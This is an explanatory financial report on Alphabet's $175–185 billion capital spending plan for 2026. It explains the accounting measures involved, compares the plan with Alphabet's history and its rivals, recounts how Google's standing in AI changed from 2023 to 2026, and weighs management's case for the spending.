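# Alphabet's 2026 capital spending plan of $175–185 billion

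## What Alphabet announced in February 2026

Alphabet Inc. is the American holding company that owns Google. Advertising on Google Search, YouTube and partner websites brought in $294.7 billion of its $402.8 billion revenue in 2025. Alphabet also sells subscriptions, apps and phones, rents out computing power and software through Google Cloud, and funds younger businesses it calls Other Bets, such as the self-driving taxi firm Waymo. AI has made the data centres behind these businesses much more expensive. Alphabet writes in its *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator, that AI products need more computing power than its older ones did.

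On 4 February 2026, Alphabet forecast capital expenditures of $175–185 billion for the year. Capital expenditure (capex) is money spent on things a company will use for years, such as buildings and machines. It excludes wages and electricity. Alphabet had spent $91.4 billion in 2025, so the plan would nearly double its capex. Alphabet has since raised the forecast. Sophia and Cai (2026), in *Google increases capex forecast again after cloud-driven quarterly beat*, reported a range of $195–205 billion on 22 July.

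### What the money was meant to buy

Alphabet gave the forecast on its quarterly call with stock analysts, transcribed in *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026). The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, stated the range in one sentence, and the chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, gave nearly all of the detail.

Ashkenazi named four uses for the computing capacity but gave no dollar figure for any of them. Some would go to Google DeepMind, the group's AI laboratory, to develop frontier models (the most capable ones, such as Google's Gemini). Some would improve Search, YouTube and the other consumer products, and raise the returns advertisers get from them. Some would serve Google Cloud's customers, and some would go to "strategic investments" in Other Bets.

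Alphabet came closest to breaking down the spending by use when Ashkenazi answered a question from Michael Nathanson, an analyst at MoffettNathanson. Ashkenazi said that just over half of Alphabet's "ML compute" in 2026 would go to the Cloud business. ML compute is machine-learning computing, the capacity for training and running AI models. That share can't be applied to the 2026 budget, because the capacity in use that year includes chips Alphabet bought earlier, and the budget includes buildings that will not open until later. The rest of the capacity, a little under half, would go to Alphabet's own laboratory and products, which would have to recover their costs through advertising and subscriptions.

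Nathanson had asked about the split between long-lived and short-lived assets. Ashkenazi answered that about 60% of the 2025 money went on servers and 40% on data centres and networking equipment, and that 2026 would be "fairly similar". Applying that split to the February range gives roughly $105–111 billion for servers and $70–74 billion for the rest. Both estimates are slightly too high, because the split covers only what Alphabet calls technical infrastructure, which makes up the vast majority of capex, and some of the remainder goes on offices.

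The servers' two main kinds of AI chip are graphics processing units (GPUs), which Alphabet buys from Nvidia, and tensor processing units (TPUs), which Google designs itself. Ashkenazi described the 40% as "long duration assets", and a data-centre building can last 40 years or more. But the 40% also includes networking equipment, which Alphabet writes off over about the same period as servers, so less than 40% of the budget will still be useful in the 2040s. Alphabet does not disclose the exact share.

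The range excludes some large outlays. Ashkenazi said that Alphabet builds most of its data centres and occasionally leases others. Capex includes the cost of building data centres but not the rent on leased ones. Acquisitions are reported separately, and Alphabet expected to complete two in 2026: the security company Wiz, for $32 billion, and Intersect, a developer of data centres and energy projects, for $4.8 billion plus its debts. The electricity to run the machines is also excluded because it is an operating expense.

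### Timing, and why the total could move

Ashkenazi expected spending to keep "ramping over the course of the year". Alphabet had spent $27.9 billion in the last quarter of 2025, and the February range implies an average of about $45 billion a quarter in 2026. If spending in the first quarter of 2026 had only matched the previous quarter's, the other three quarters would have had to average around $51 billion to reach the midpoint of the range.

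She also warned that the availability of supply, component prices and the timing of cash payments could change the reported total. If chips arrive late, both the spending and the computing capacity slip into the following year. If component prices rise, capex rises without adding capacity, so a higher capex forecast does not necessarily mean that a company plans to build more. Payment timing matters because Alphabet's capex figure is the "purchases of property and equipment" line in its cash flow statement, which records spending when cash is paid. A bill paid in January instead of December therefore counts towards the next year's total. At the end of 2025, according to its accounts, Alphabet owed $15.1 billion for property and equipment, up from $10.3 billion a year earlier.

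Eric Sheridan of Goldman Sachs asked how the new budget would close the gap between the demand for computing and the supply. Pichai said the company had been supply-constrained, meaning that demand exceeded its computing capacity, and that he expected this to last through 2026. How far the gap closed that year depended on what Alphabet had done in prior years. Alphabet describes its data-centre projects as generally multi-year, since it has to acquire land and construct buildings before it installs servers. A good part of the money in the February plan was therefore for 2027 and after, so results from 2026 alone can't fully show whether it was well spent.

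### The accounting terms, with an invented example

Much of the argument about the budget depends on which measure is used, and different measures can support opposite conclusions for years. The example of a small, made-up company shows why.

Suppose the company rents out computing. Each year it collects $100 million more in cash from customers than it pays in wages, power bills and taxes. That $100 million is its *operating cash flow*, the cash a business brings in from its operations before capital expenditure (capex). For simplicity, we'll assume it stays the same every year. The company now buys one enormous server for $60 million in cash, so its capex for the year is $60 million. *Free cash flow* is operating cash flow minus capex, so it drops to $40 million. That is what remains for dividends, share buybacks, paying down debt or saving. The next year the company has no capex, and free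 cash flow returns to $100 million.

The purchase reduces profit more gradually. The company expects the server to last six years (its *useful life*), so accountants spread the cost evenly over that time, as a yearly charge of $10 million called *depreciation*. The company pays the full $60 million in the year of the purchase, but the purchase lowers profit by $10 million in that year and in each of the next five, for the same total.

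Two details about depreciation matter for a company in Alphabet's position. First, the useful life is an estimate. If the made-up company assumed four years instead of six, the yearly charge would be $15 million, and profit would look worse even though cash spending hadn't changed. Second, depreciation starts only when the asset is ready for use. If a server spends its first six months waiting for its building to be finished, the company has spent the full $60 million in cash, but none of it has yet reduced profit.

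When a company increases its capital spending every year, depreciation lags behind that spending until the growth slows, and in the meantime profit looks healthier than free cash flow. Alphabet's capital spending in 2025 was $91.4 billion, while its depreciation was $21.1 billion, up 38% from $15.3 billion in 2024. In February, Ashkenazi told analysts to expect depreciation to grow faster in 2026 as machines that Alphabet had already bought came into use.

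If a customer signs a three-year contract, with no right to cancel, to rent the server for $30 million a year, the company has a *backlog* of $90 million on the day of signing. Backlog is revenue that customers have contracted for but the company has not yet earned. A year later, the company has booked $30 million as revenue and the backlog is down to $60 million. If the server arrives late, the company books the revenue later. Alphabet reported a backlog of $242.8 billion at the end of 2025, almost all of it in Google Cloud, and expected to turn just over half of it into revenue within 24 months. The figure leaves out cancellable contracts and those with an original term of a year or less. It does not measure profit, since Alphabet still has to buy and run the machines needed to fulfil the contracts.

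The $175–185 billion was *guidance*, a company's public forecast of its own figures. A company may revise its guidance at any time and is not bound to meet it. For example, in October 2025, on Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025), Ashkenazi raised the capex guidance for 2025 from $85 billion to $91–93 billion. Actual capex for 2025 was near the bottom of the new range.

### The plan against Alphabet's own history

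The table uses figures from Alphabet's annual reports for 2024 and 2025. Amounts are in billions of dollars, and free cash flow is the third column minus the fourth.

| Year | Revenue | Operating cash flow | Capex | Free cash flow | Capex as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 282.8 | 91.5 | 31.5 | 60.0 | 11% |
| 2023 | 307.4 | 101.7 | 32.3 | 69.5 | 10% |
| 2024 | 350.0 | 125.3 | 52.5 | 72.8 | 15% |
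| 2025 | 402.8 | 164.7 | 91.4 | 73.3 | 23% |

Alphabet's capital spending barely changed between 2022 and 2023, then grew by 63% in 2024 and 74% in 2025. The midpoint of the February range, $180 billion, would have been a further 97% increase. Bloomberg's *Alphabet Plans Record Spending in Race to Win AI Customers* (2026) put the 2026 plan above the three prior years combined. Those years total $176.2 billion, so this is true for all but the bottom $1.2 billion of the range.

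The plan equaled 43% to 46% of Alphabet's 2025 revenue. That comparison slightly overstates the burden, because revenue was still growing, but capital spending was around a tenth of revenue as recently as 2023.

In 2025, Alphabet's operating cash flow and capex each rose by about $39 billion, so free cash flow barely changed. The capex range announced in February 2026 was larger than all of 2025's operating cash flow. If operating cash flow had stayed flat in 2026, spending within that range would have left free cash flow at negative $10–20 billion.

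Operating cash flow would have had to grow 6% in 2026 to cover the bottom of the range and 12% to cover the top. It had grown 31% in 2025, although a US tax law of July 2025 had raised that year's figure somewhat by letting companies deduct equipment and research costs sooner. Another year of 31% growth would have left more than $30 billion after capital spending, even at the top of the range. On the figures available in February, the plan removed most of the margin between operating cash flow and capital spending, but it did not commit Alphabet to negative free cash flow.

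Mark Shmulik of Bernstein asked on the call whether Alphabet was working toward a target for operating income or free cash flow. Ashkenazi described a "highly rigorous framework" in which management estimates what each proposed investment could yield, sets a total for the company, and then divides it up. She said management also considered cash flow and the health of the balance sheet, but she named no minimum for either.

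### The plan against expectations and rivals

On the October call, Alphabet had told investors to expect "a significant increase in CapEx" for 2026, with details to follow, and Ashkenazi had said that demand would probably stay ahead of supply through that year. Analysts had to estimate the amount themselves, and their estimates were far too low.

A consensus forecast is the average forecast of the analysts a data firm polls, so it varies with the firm's panel. IEEE ComSoc's *Alphabet’s 2026 capex forecast soars* (2026), a post on an engineering society's technology blog, reports a consensus of $115.26 billion from LSEG, the London Stock Exchange's data business, and one of $119.5 billion from Bloomberg. The midpoint of Alphabet's range was about $65 billion above LSEG's figure and $60 billion above Bloomberg's. Even the bottom of the range exceeded Bloomberg's figure by more than $55 billion,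 which is more than Alphabet's total capex in 2024.

Analysts may have reached their consensus of $115–120 billion by assuming that Alphabet would spend slightly more than its late-2025 rate, which comes to about $112 billion over four quarters. That would still have been an increase of 26% to 31% over 2025, but Alphabet was planning to speed up its spending again.

Alphabet's rivals had similar plans. Amazon planned to spend about $200 billion in 2026 and Meta as much as $135 billion, Fortune (2026) reported. Analysts expected Microsoft to spend almost $105 billion in its fiscal year ending in June, according to Bloomberg. Bloomberg's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026) put the four companies' combined forecasts for 2026 at about $650 billion, with Alphabet accounting for a little over a quarter.

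## How investors came to see Alphabet as an AI leader

When Alphabet announced its budget in February 2026, many investors had only recently come to regard it as a leader in AI. For most of the previous three years, analysts had described Google as behind OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. As late as May 2025, one witness's remarks in court about chatbots and Google Search caused Alphabet's shares to fall more than 7% in a day.

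### The laggard years

OpenAI released its chatbot, ChatGPT, in late November 2022. It answered questions in plain sentences, while Google's search engine returned a list of links with adverts among them. Bergen and Purnell (2025), in *Google, the sleeping giant in global AI race, now ‘fully awake’*, recall that analysts, a Google engineer and even Google's former chief executive later said the company was behind. This was awkward for Google, which had pioneered the technology underneath the chatbot that people were using.

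Google introduced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. An advertisement on Twitter showed Bard answering a question about which James Webb Space Telescope discoveries a parent could share with a nine-year-old. One of Bard's answers was that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system. Olson (2023) pointed out in *Google’s AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad* that another telescope had done that in 2004.

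On 8 February, Alphabet's shares fell as much as 9% and the company lost $100 billion in market value, according to a Reuters report in TechCentral. The error about a telescope probably wasn't the only cause. Reuters also reported that a Google event had failed to impress, and that Microsoft had announced that week that it would build ChatGPT into its Bing search engine. A mistake about a telescope costs a company almost nothing directly, but investors seem to have read it as a sign that Google was rushing to catch up.

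Later in 2023 and afterwards, Google worked to catch up. It put its AI work under Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. For years DeepMind had pursued research in areas such as protein folding, which led to a Nobel Prize but added little to Google's profits. After the reorganisation it concentrated on general-purpose models to compete with OpenAI's. Bergen and Purnell note that the change ran into problems, including a botched launch of an image generator.

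By 2025 investors worried less about embarrassing demonstrations than about Google Search itself. On 7 May, Eddy Cue, Apple's head of services, testified in an antitrust case against Google that Google searches in Safari, Apple's web browser, had fallen the month before for the first time in more than 20 years. Cue attributed the fall to people using AI tools. Alphabet's shares dropped more than 7% that day, according to the NZ Herald.

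The fear had some basis, but the data available then did not show chatbots replacing Search. Google responded that total searches were still growing, including those from Apple devices, where people can also search outside Safari. In *An Apple exec suggested AI chatbots were eroding Google’s search business*, Kahn cites figures from the analytics firms SparkToro and Datos showing that Google searches grew more than 20% in 2024 and that ChatGPT's traffic was about 1% of Google Search's.

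Kahn also found reasons to worry. According to the analytics firm Statcounter, Google's share of search-engine traffic had slipped from about 93% to just under 90% since ChatGPT's debut. Another firm, SimilarWeb, estimated that ChatGPT accounted for about 80% of all chatbot use and Google's AI tools for 5.6%. Google's managers were concerned too. The executive in charge of its advertising business said that "the writing is on the wall", according to notes from an October 2024 meeting that came out at the trial.

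### The reversal, September 2025 to January 2026

The first big rise in Alphabet's shares came from a court ruling and had little to do with the quality of Google's AI. The US government had sued Google in 2020 over its dominance of search, and in 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had broken antitrust law. He still had to decide on a remedy, and investors feared a break-up.

On 2 September 2025, Mehta let Google keep its Chrome browser and Android phone system and continue paying partners such as Apple to feature its search engine. He barred Google from signing exclusive deals that made its search engine or its Gemini AI the default on devices, and ordered it to share some search data with competitors (Kahn and Oreskovic, 2025, *Judge rules Google must share some search data*). Alphabet's shares closed more than 9% higher the next day, adding about $210 billion to its value, according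 to The Financial Express.

Lichtenberg (2025), in *Google stock hits all-time high after government backs down*, quotes Mehta's remark that generative AI had "changed the course of this case". Chatbots had frightened Alphabet's shareholders in May, but in September they helped the company avoid a break-up, because they gave the judge a reason to think that Google would face real competition anyway. Bank of America's analysts thought the ruling might remove one of two large worries about the stock, though the other, whether people would keep searching with Google, remained.

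Alphabet's shares were cheap at the time. BNN Bloomberg (2025) put them at 20.3 times expected earnings, a lower ratio than for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, or for the other members of the "Magnificent Seven", a group of large technology stocks. A low ratio usually means that investors doubt profits will grow or last. The doubts about Search and the threat of a break-up could each explain Alphabet's discount. The company was worth $2.6 trillion on the day of the ruling. Fortune (2025) reported that it had passed $3 trillion by 15 September.

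For years Google had been, in effect, the only user of its AI chips, called TPUs. In October 2025 Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models and competes with Google, said it would use up to a million of them in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars. On 24 November the technology publication The Information reported that Meta was in talks to use TPUs in its own data centres from 2027. The next day Alphabet's shares rose as much as 3.2%, while Nvidia's fell as much as 5.5%. Investors evidently thought Google might take business from Nvidia, the dominant seller of AI chips.

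Between those two reports, on 14 November, Berkshire Hathaway, the investment company Warren Buffett then ran, disclosed a new stake in Alphabet. It held 17.85 million shares at the end of September, worth $4.3 billion, according to Reuters' *Berkshire reveals new $4.3 billion Alphabet stake, sells more Apple* (2025). Alphabet's shares rose as much as 5.2% on the next trading day, 17 November, and closed roughly 3% higher, according to RTTNews' *Alphabet Shares Rise As Berkshire Hathaway Reveals Major New Stake* (2025).

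Berkshire's stake was less than 0.2% of Alphabet, so it mattered mainly as an endorsement from an investor with a long history of avoiding fast-growing technology firms. But Steve Sosnick of Interactive Brokers doubted that Buffett had any role in the purchase, according to Reuters' *Alphabet races toward $4 trillion valuation as AI-fueled gains accelerate* (2025). Berkshire bought the shares before Google released its next flagship model, so the purchase could not have been a response to that model.

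That model was Gemini 3, which Google launched on 18 November. It took first place on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult questions from many academic fields. Alphabet's shares rose close to 7% in morning trading after the launch, according to Somatirtha's *Alphabet Stocks Report a Record High on Gemini 3 Launch*. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the model "clearly a tier 1 LLM", meaning one of the best large language models. OpenAI's own new model, GPT-5, had underwhelmed some users earlier that year, which made Google look better by comparison.

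Alphabet was worth $3.82 trillion by 24 November. The Berkshire disclosure, the release of Gemini 3 and the report about Meta all came within seven trading days, so we can't tell from the share price how much each contributed. Cloud was also growing quickly, as later results confirmed.

The last of the main events came on 12 January 2026, when Apple and Google announced that Apple would base the next generation of its AI models on Gemini, including those behind a new version of its voice assistant, Siri. In their joint statement, the companies said Apple had concluded "after careful evaluation" that Google's technology was the most capable foundation for its models (Google, 2026). Dan Ives, an analyst at Wedbush Securities, called the deal a "major validation moment for Google" (Fortune, 2026).

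Apple's choice of Google is better evidence of Alphabet's strength in AI than most praise, because Apple could have picked another supplier and already had an arrangement with OpenAI. The companies did not disclose the terms, but Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026) cites its earlier report that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year, which would be only about a quarter of one percent of Alphabet's 2025 revenue.

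The same day, Alphabet's market value briefly reached $4 trillion for the first time. Its shares rose as much as 1.7% to a record $334.04, then gave up the gain (Profit, 2026). Alphabet had overtaken Apple the week before to become the world's second most valuable company, after Nvidia. Its shares had risen about 65% over 2025, according to Reuters' *Alphabet hits $4 trillion valuation as AI refocus lifts sentiment* (2026). They had been up less than 12% for the year on the eve of Mehta's ruling, so most of the gain came in the last four months.

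### What had changed, and what had not

On 3 March 2026, a month after Alphabet announced its budget, the Morgan Stanley analyst Brian Nowak interviewed Ashkenazi at the bank's technology conference. According to Alphabet's (2026) transcript, Nowak said the company had been worth about $2 trillion a year earlier, when investors were asking whether AI would disrupt Search, and was now worth almost $4 trillion. He asked what had changed inside the company.

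"The core strategy hasn't really changed," Ashkenazi answered. She said the company had long combined its own chips and data centres with AI research and products used around the world. The change she described was that Google was now turning research into products much faster.

The dates partly support the finance chief's account of Alphabet's success as the result of a long-standing plan, though she had obvious reasons to present it that way. Google introduced its first TPU in 2015 and reorganised its AI laboratories in 2023, when investors were still calling it a laggard. Supplying TPUs to outsiders on the scale of the Anthropic deal, however, was more recent.

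If the strategy and many of the assets were already there, much of the rise must have come from investors raising their estimates of what those assets would earn. The ratio of share price to earnings supports this explanation, since it rose from 20.3 in early September to 32 by 12 January, according to Axios' *Alphabet is Wall Street's AI darling* (2026). The comparison is rough because the September ratio used forecast earnings and Axios doesn't specify which earnings it used. But Alphabet's profits did not grow fast enough to explain on their own why its market value rose by half in four months, and the higher price left more room for disappointment.

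Axios gave another reason for the market's approval. Investors had begun to care about financial restraint in the autumn of 2025, and among the largest cloud companies, Alphabet spent the smallest proportion of its revenue on AI capex. The February budget, three weeks later, weakened that reason for owning the shares.

Calling Alphabet an AI leader could mean that Google had the best models, that it had the most users, or that it owned chips and data centres its competitors lacked. The evidence for each of these claims was quite different in early 2026.

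At the time of the budget, independent tests supported the claim that Google had one of the best AI models, and for a while the best. Pichai said in February's *Q4 earnings call* that Google led LMArena's rankings for text, vision and turning images into video. Two weeks later its next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, took first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines the results of several tests into one score. It scored 57, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 53, and cost less than half as much to run through the tests, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. These results were likely to date quickly, and they did not show whether Google would still have one of the best models when the new data centres opened.

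Gemini was gaining users quickly but still trailed ChatGPT. In November 2025, Google reported 650 million monthly users of the Gemini app, while OpenAI had recently reported 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT. Anyone who uses an app every week is also a monthly user, so ChatGPT's lead was larger than the two figures suggest. Gemini's monthly users rose to more than 750 million by February 2026 and passed 1 billion by late October, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026). By then, OpenAI had reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

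The app figures leave out Google's main advantage, which is that it can put AI into products people already use. For example, it shows AI-written answers above its search results. This gives its models an enormous audience, but the audience's size is weak evidence of the models' quality, since many of those people came to search and never chose Gemini. Google's position was less impressive among business customers, who do have to choose. Neil Shah of the research firm Counterpoint said in November 2025 that Google's AI trailed Microsoft's and Anthropic's in adoption by companies.

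Google's position was most distinctive in chips and data centres. Bergen and Purnell describe it as one of the few companies that make everything from the processors to the apps, so it doesn't have to pay suppliers as OpenAI does. That overstates the point a little, since Google also buys Nvidia's chips. Ownership can still lower costs. Pichai said Google had cut the cost of serving Gemini by 78% over 2025, which he credited to better use of its machines and improvements to the models.

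The outside demand for TPUs was useful evidence because it came from companies with the expertise to judge them, but that demand was narrow. Meryem Arik, who runs the AI startup Doubleword, said that TPUs appealed mainly to a handful of companies with very large computing bills, and that customers who adopted them were locked into Google's cloud. The Anthropic deal was not evidence of Gemini's quality, because Google was supplying machines to a company that would use them to build and run a competing model. Alphabet could therefore profit from its data centres even if its own models fell behind, as they did for part of 2026.

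### Whether the description held in 2026

In May 2026, at Google's annual developer conference, Pichai said that Google's next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, would arrive in June, but it did not. On 16 July Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the model was months behind schedule while Google worked on its abilities, particularly in coding. OpenAI and Anthropic were ahead in coding, which mattered a great deal commercially because companies were paying for AI that could write and test programs.

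Google had also lost two senior researchers to rivals: Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of the Gemini project, and John Jumper, a Nobel laureate at Google DeepMind (Sophia and Singh, *Alphabet's Gemini delay, spending worries loom over earnings*). Poor morale at the laboratory, described by half a dozen current and former employees, contributed to the delays, according to Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026). Alphabet's shares fell about 9% between late April and 21 July and did worse than the other Magnificent Seven stocks, although worries about spending also contributed.

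Analysts asked Pichai about the delay on the July earnings call. He conceded that Google needed to improve in coding but said it was still at the frontier in many respects (Sophia and Cai, *Pichai pushes back on claims Google is losing ground in AI race*). He promised that Gemini 4, a significantly larger model already in training, would compete with the best, and said Google planned to release models "almost at a monthly cadence".

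By early September, Google's highest-ranked model on the Artificial Analysis index was Gemini 3.8 Flash, in tenth place. "Flash" is Google's name for its smaller, faster and cheaper models. Shao (2026) notes in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* that Meta's newest model had just passed every model Google offered.

A single ranking was somewhat unfair to Google because the company had been working on cheap models. On DeepSWE, a test of whether an AI agent can turn a short request into a working change to an existing program, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 each succeeded about 74% of the time, but Gemini cost an average of $2.36 per task and Opus $11.84. For a company without enough computing capacity for all its customers, a cheap model that performs this well may be worth more than a slightly better one that needs several times the computing. But in September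 Google did not have the best model available, which customers with the hardest problems often want.

There is some evidence that a shortage of computing contributed to the delay to 3.5 Pro, which would be an argument for the budget. Shao reports that changes to the large Pro models need more computing than changes to Flash, so fewer teams can test ideas at once, and that Google's supply was tight. Pichai also said that Google was putting much of its computing and effort into Gemini 4. But Shao also cites a Wall Street Journal report that Google discarded several candidates for 3.5 Pro because they improved too little on Flash. Extra chips might have allowed more attempts, but they would not have brought back Shazeer and Jumper, and it's hard to say how much sooner the model would have come.

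Google recovered in the autumn. Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) announced the first Gemini 4 model on 30 September, describing it as a model for coding, office work and defence against cyberattacks. Google gave it first to trusted cybersecurity teams and made it generally available on 13 October. Gemini 4 Carbon followed about two weeks later, according to the German report *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026). The testing firm Artificial Analysis put Carbon at the top of its index in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), less than two months after Google had ranked tenth.

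Competitors responded within weeks. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. It set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests, according to the research group Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had held the previous record of 169, so Google had not led this index even with Carbon. On 17 November, Epoch found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that OpenAI's newest model roughly tied Anthropic's.

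Artificial Analysis also ranked an OpenAI model second on its own index in November, so at most one Google model ranked above it. On 18 November, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Google's latest model, Gemini 4 Neon, was slightly better than Carbon and cost about 17% less per task.

The two indexes can disagree because they include different tests and weight them differently. Artificial Analysis also revises its index, which combined ten tests in February but nine in the later version 5.0.1, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. February's score of 57 therefore can't be compared with autumn scores. The models' rankings at any one time are more informative. Google ranked first in February, tenth in September and first again in October, and on Epoch's index it was behind Anthropic and OpenAI in November. This record makes Google better described as one of three leading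 developers than as the leader. The servers Alphabet was buying would last about six years, but an investor who valued the company for having the best model would have had to change the valuation several times in one year.

According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind said in October that using AI to do AI research had not significantly sped up its overall progress, although AI was writing most of its production code. It attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing and more organisational investment. If that is right, some of Alphabet's capex had already bought a better model, which is the link supporters of the budget need. But DeepMind didn't separate the two causes, so we can't tell how much the computing contributed, or whether doubling it again would help as much.

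The same laboratory later gave more weight to AI's own contribution. In an interview published on 29 November, Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in Google's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The two accounts are compatible if the effect grew during the autumn. AI that does research also needs computing to run its experiments. But competitors can also use their own models to help build new ones, so even a large effect would not necessarily put Google ahead.

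## The case for spending this much

Pichai made the main argument for the February budget well before it was announced, on 23 July 2024, during Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024). Ross Sandler of Barclays suggested that the big cloud companies had gone from too little AI capacity to roughly enough, and might have too much by 2025. Pichai replied that for Google "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". If Google did build too much, he said, the infrastructure would last a long time and the company could use it for other purposes.

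Pichai was comparing two losses, so the argument can hold even if strong demand is unlikely. Suppose a company would lose $100 billion in business if it built too little and demand were strong, and would waste $20 billion if it built too much and demand were weak. With these invented numbers, building is the better bet whenever the chance of strong demand is above one in six.

The argument doesn't determine how much Alphabet should build, though. The possible waste grows with the budget, and the February 2026 plan averages about $45 billion a quarter, up from $13 billion when Pichai made the comparison. Even if his judgement was right then, it could be wrong at the higher level of spending.

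Pichai was still making this argument in November 2025, when an employee asked at a staff meeting how Google was protecting itself in case an AI bubble burst. He answered that the risk of underinvesting was "pretty high", according to a CNBC report cited in SemiWiki's *All-hands meeting coinciding with GA of Ironwood release reveals extent of AI*. In April, Fortune (2026) still described Alphabet as betting that overspending on AI was better than falling behind. Alphabet's executives justified the $175–185 billion figure with more specific claims about demand, construction times and costs.

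### Demand and the time it takes to build

Alphabet had been reporting a shortage of computing capacity for a year before it announced the budget. On the *2024 Q4 Earnings Call* in February 2025, Ashkenazi said the company had ended 2024 with more demand for its AI products than it had capacity to meet, and promised more capacity during 2025. In July she expected supply to stay tight going into 2026. At the November staff meeting, Pichai said that Google Cloud's results, already very good, would have been "much better" with more computing, and by February 2026 he expected the shortage to last all year.

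Alphabet's computing shortage persisted despite a 74% rise in capital spending, which is good evidence of strong demand at the prices it was charging. Selling computing below cost could also have caused a shortage, but Cloud's operating margin rose from 17.5% to 30.1% over 2025, which makes that explanation unlikely for Cloud as a whole. In May 2026, after the budget announcement, S&P Global (2026) noted that demand still exceeded capacity for some Cloud workloads.

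The second claim is that Alphabet had to commit the money before it could be sure of the demand. On Alphabet's *2025 Q2 Earnings Call* (2025) in July, Doug Anmuth of JPMorgan asked how the company could add $10 billion to that year's capex and still be short of capacity. Pichai answered that the extra investment would pay off in later years. In February 2026 he added that some time horizons in the supply chain were getting longer. When Mark Shmulik asked the executives what kept them up at night, Pichai named computing capacity and the shortages of power, land and supplies that limited it. Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet plans to double capex spending to a possible $185 billion*, inferred that Pichai was worried about how long it takes to turn the money into working data centres.

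Shay Boloor, a strategist at the research firm Futurum Equities, had described similar limits. He told Fortune (2025) that power, cooling, network bandwidth and construction time, rather than a lack of ambition, held back Google and its competitors.

Long lead times are a reason to start early, but they also make mistakes more likely, because Alphabet has to guess several years ahead what customers will want. The argument for starting early is strongest for land, buildings and power connections, which fall within the 40% of spending that goes on data centres and networking. Alphabet could in principle put up the buildings first and order some of the servers later, once it knew more about demand. How long it could wait depended on how early its chip suppliers wanted orders, which it didn't disclose.

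### How Alphabet arrived at the figure

At the Morgan Stanley conference in March 2026, Brian Nowak asked what analysis Alphabet did to ensure that a doubled budget would earn a return. Ashkenazi's answer, in Alphabet's transcript, is the most detailed public account of how the company sets its capital spending.

Ashkenazi's team adds up demand for computing from Cloud customers and Alphabet's own businesses. It then works out how much computing that demand requires and what it would cost, which produces the $175–185 billion range for 2026. The team also estimates what the investment in each use would bring in. Ashkenazi said these investments range from those with fairly certain near-term returns to early experiments, as Waymo was five or ten years ago. Once Alphabet commits the money, the team tracks the results frequently and can give a business more capacity or move some of it elsewhere.

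This is a sensible procedure, but Ashkenazi didn't give the minimum return a project must earn or an example of a request that Alphabet had turned down. The procedure is also more reliable for Cloud, where the team can look at signed contracts and their profit, than for Search and YouTube, where it has to estimate how many more searches or adverts the extra computing will produce. When Michael Nathanson asked about returns on Alphabet's third-quarter call in October 2025, Ashkenazi said they were easiest for outsiders to see in Cloud. For Search and YouTube, she described better products but didn't give a rate of return.

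The return on Gemini is even harder to estimate. Ashkenazi called it a "foundational layer" that supports the whole company, so some of the profit from Search, Cloud and YouTube is a return on the money spent developing it. Alphabet has no obviously correct way to decide how much of that profit to credit to Gemini, and the estimated return on DeepMind's share of the computing depends heavily on that choice.

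### Why 2025 ended above its plan

Alphabet's 2025 record gives some idea of how well the method predicts spending. In February the company planned capex of about $75 billion, but it raised the forecast in July and again in October, and ended up spending 22% more than it first planned. Investors didn't seem to mind at the time. Alphabet's shares rose 6% in extended trading after the October increase, according to The Star's *Alphabet hikes capex again after earnings beat on strong ad, cloud demand* (2025), although the company had also beaten analysts' revenue expectations.

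Ashkenazi gave two reasons for the overshoot. The first was timing, because Alphabet pays sooner if builders finish a data centre early or chips arrive ahead of schedule. The second was that demand exceeded what the company had expected at the start of the year, so it tried to buy more. She said it could add only so much within the same year, because data centres and components take time. In July she had attributed the first $10 billion increase to additional servers, the timing of their delivery and faster construction, mainly for Cloud customers.

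Early deliveries only move spending from one year to another, while servers ordered to meet new demand add to the total. Ashkenazi didn't say how much of the $16.4 billion overshoot came from each. But if it had come mostly from early deliveries, that would have reduced spending in 2026, which Alphabet instead planned to nearly double. So higher demand, or at least higher forecasts of demand, must explain most of the growth over the two years.

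Supporters of the budget can fairly say that Alphabet's 2025 plan was too small. That doesn't show the 2026 plan was the right size, because a company that has just underestimated demand may overcorrect.

### If some of the capacity turned out to be surplus

Pichai also argued in 2024 that if Google built too much infrastructure, it could use the surplus elsewhere in the company. In February 2025, Ashkenazi said Alphabet could repurpose capacity between Search, Google DeepMind and Cloud customers. In March 2026 she called this "fungibility" and said it was "incredibly important". Alphabet mostly uses TPUs for its own work, so a machine that one team no longer needs will often suit another.

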